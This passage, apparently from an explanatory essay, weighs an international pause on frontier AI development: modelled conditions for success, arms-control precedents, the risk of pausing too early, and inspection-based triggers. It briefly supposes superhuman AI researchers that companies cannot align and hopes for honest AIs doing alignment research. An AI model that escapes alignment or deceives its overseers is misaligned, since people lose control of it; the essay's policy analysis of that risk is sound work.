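If research is at least 63 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the limit may be reachable. A five-year pause would lower that requirement to 28 percent, but the agreement would have to hold more than three times as long as the baseline allows. Cheaper monitoring or slower chip growth would help with both problems by letting the pause last longer. These results come from a model with chosen inputs, and nobody knows the value of $a$.

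The history of arms control is more encouraging about how long agreements can last than about how quickly they can be reached. The treaty limiting missile defences that came out of SALT I lasted 30 years, and New START lasted 15. Both were between governments that spied on each other constantly. But each side kept enough warheads to deter an attack, so cheating mattered less than it might with AI. A five-year AI pause would be shorter than either treaty, though five years is a long time in the AI industry.

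### Whether a pause now would be too early

The opposite objection is that a pause beginning in 2027 would use up researchers' best opportunity too early. If the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert is right, a two-year pause would end in 2029 with about 20 years still to go. Researchers would have spent it studying models that looked nothing like the dangerous ones, and the public might be less willing to accept another pause. Naam's figures make this worry reasonable, because a system that can reliably do only 16 minutes of real research work won't soon replace the people who built it and can't do much of their alignment research either.

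Kokotajlo hopes that honest AIs will do most of the alignment research, which is another reason not to pause before such AIs exist. Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, still call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or greatly slow frontier development. They think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one.

A pause that starts too early delays the benefits of AI and uses up political support, but one that starts too late may miss the only chance to stop. This favors erring on the early side, though only to a point, because a premature pause could discredit a later one. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should superintelligence take longer.

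Governments could meet both tests by negotiating now and making the halt depend on evidence. They would agree on inspections and on a trigger, such as a measured share of AI research that AI does without people, and both would stop when either country reached it. But the best measurements come from inside the companies, and neither Beijing nor Washington would be likely to rely on a report from which a company in the other country had removed most of the important evidence. Inspectors from both countries would therefore need the kind of access that METR had, and the right to tell their governments what they found.

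Kokotajlo does not expect any of this to happen soon enough. Asked in July whether people would solve alignment, he said they probably would if they carried out Plan A really well, but that overall "we are not going to solve these problems in time". Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, happens at 5 to 20 percent, and he has since shortened his forecast for when AI research will be automated. He mostly doubts that governments will act, since he thinks researchers could probably solve the technical problem if governments gave them the time.
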